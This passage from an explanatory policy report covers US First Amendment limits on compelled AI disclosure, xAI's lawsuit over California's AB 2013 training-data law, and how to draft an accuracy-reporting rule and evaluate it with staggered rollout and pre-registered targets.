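xAI has made a stronger claim about California's AB 2013, which requires summaries of training data. It told a court that enforcing the law would "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Its concern is that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals what to collect. An error rate would help rivals far less.

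### Free speech limits in the United States

The First Amendment protects companies from some laws that force them to speak as well as from laws that silence them. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that a disclosure law's fate often depends on which of three tests a court applies:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when the government dictates what someone must say. The law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass.
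- Intermediate scrutiny, from the 1980 case *Central Hudson*, applies to commercial speech such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, is the most lenient. The required information must be purely factual and uncontroversial, the law must be reasonably related to a substantial interest, and the duty must not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

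The *Zauderer* test seems to fit a requirement to publish a test score, but courts have become less willing to use it. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics tell patients about services the state offered, including abortion. The Court reasoned that the notice was not about the clinics' own services and that abortion was a controversial subject.

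Companies have since argued that scientific disputes make a disclosure controversial too. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a local rule requiring shops to warn customers about radiation from mobile phones. But courts have struck down required cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

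A later case concerned a California law that made large social media companies report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote for the Ninth Circuit that the reports were not commercial speech, because they would reveal companies' opinions on disputed political subjects, and that the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. The fact that consumers might find the reports useful did not make them commercial speech. Smith pointed out that some consumers might also want to know the political affiliations of a platform's managers, but a law requiring companies to reveal them would not be regulating commercial speech.

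#### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025 and asked for an order suspending the law while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on March 4, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare products. For example, a consumer might want to know whether a model had learned from certain medical data in order to judge whether it was reliable enough for her purposes.

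Bernal was inclined to consider the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases of misleading advertising. He said further evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that the law required more than necessary. xAI therefore had "a distinct possibility of prevailing", though it had not shown it was likely to.

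xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18, 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court had not published a decision by November 28. AB 2013 remains in force, and the lower court has paused its own proceedings. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

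If the court applied strict scrutiny to AB 2013, its ruling could put other AI disclosure laws, including SB 53, at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer who helped to organise a brief supporting California, told Transformer that transparency is "the floor for AI governance". A group of AI researchers told the court that undisclosed training data can hide benchmark contamination, which bears directly on accuracy figures, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). On the other side, the Washington Legal Foundation (2025) argues that courts should approve compelled commercial speech only when it prevents fraud. Under that rule, a law that required accuracy figures from every developer, including those that had made no misleading claim, would not qualify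 for the lenient test.

#### Drafting a quality rule that can survive

Requiring an accuracy figure should be easier to defend than requiring a summary of training data. The figure answers the question in Bernal's example more directly and reveals less about how the developer built the product. But a company could still argue that experts disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements, tie them to the product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A law could therefore require a developer to publish its score on a named test, with the date and settings. Requiring the developer to declare its model unreliable, or to report on how it handles election misinformation, would be riskier.

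Courts may resist requiring developers to disclose even a plain score if the score is bad. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more cautious about disclosures that make a product look harmful than about those that explain how it works, and a high error rate arguably does both. If a court applies intermediate scrutiny, the state will need evidence that the figures help users, as accuracy labels did in some experiments. A short list of figures would also be easier to justify than a long one.

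### Testing a rule once it is in force

A regulator that wants to know whether its rule works has to start measuring before the rule takes effect, and preferably before anyone announces it, because developers may start improving their products once they hear about it. It should test the products and record which ones people choose and how often they complain. The law should give it access to the usage data it needs.

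The rule should then take effect at different times for different kinds of product, in random order. Starting in some states before others would not work well, because developers usually sell the same model everywhere. Suppose the share of wrong answers falls from 10% to 7% in the kinds of product that the rule covers first, and from 10% to 8% in those it does not yet cover. The rule then accounts for about 1 percentage point of the 3-point drop, and general progress in AI probably accounts for the other 2.

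The comparison needs enough product categories. If a regulator randomly picks three of six categories to start first, there are 20 possible choices, so even a useless rule has a 1 in 20 chance of covering exactly the three that would have improved most anyway. With six of 12, the chance is 1 in 924. The regulator could also show the figures to a random half of users within each covered category. This would measure how much the figures change users' own choices, while the comparison between categories would also capture how developers respond.

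Before the first results arrive, the regulator should publish the outcomes it will judge the rule by and the size of effect that would justify keeping it. A regulator that tests 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect even if the rule does nothing. For the $4 million rule in the opening example, the target would be an improvement worth at least 15 cents to each user.

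Finally, the law should expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The date must leave time for the evaluation. If the first products start in year one and the last in year three, the regulator might report in year four and the law could expire in year five. The American government gave the HTI-1 rule much less time before proposing to cut it back. However, developers that expect the rule to lapse have less reason to invest in better products. The legislature can reduce this problem by committing in advance to renew the rule if it meets the published targets.
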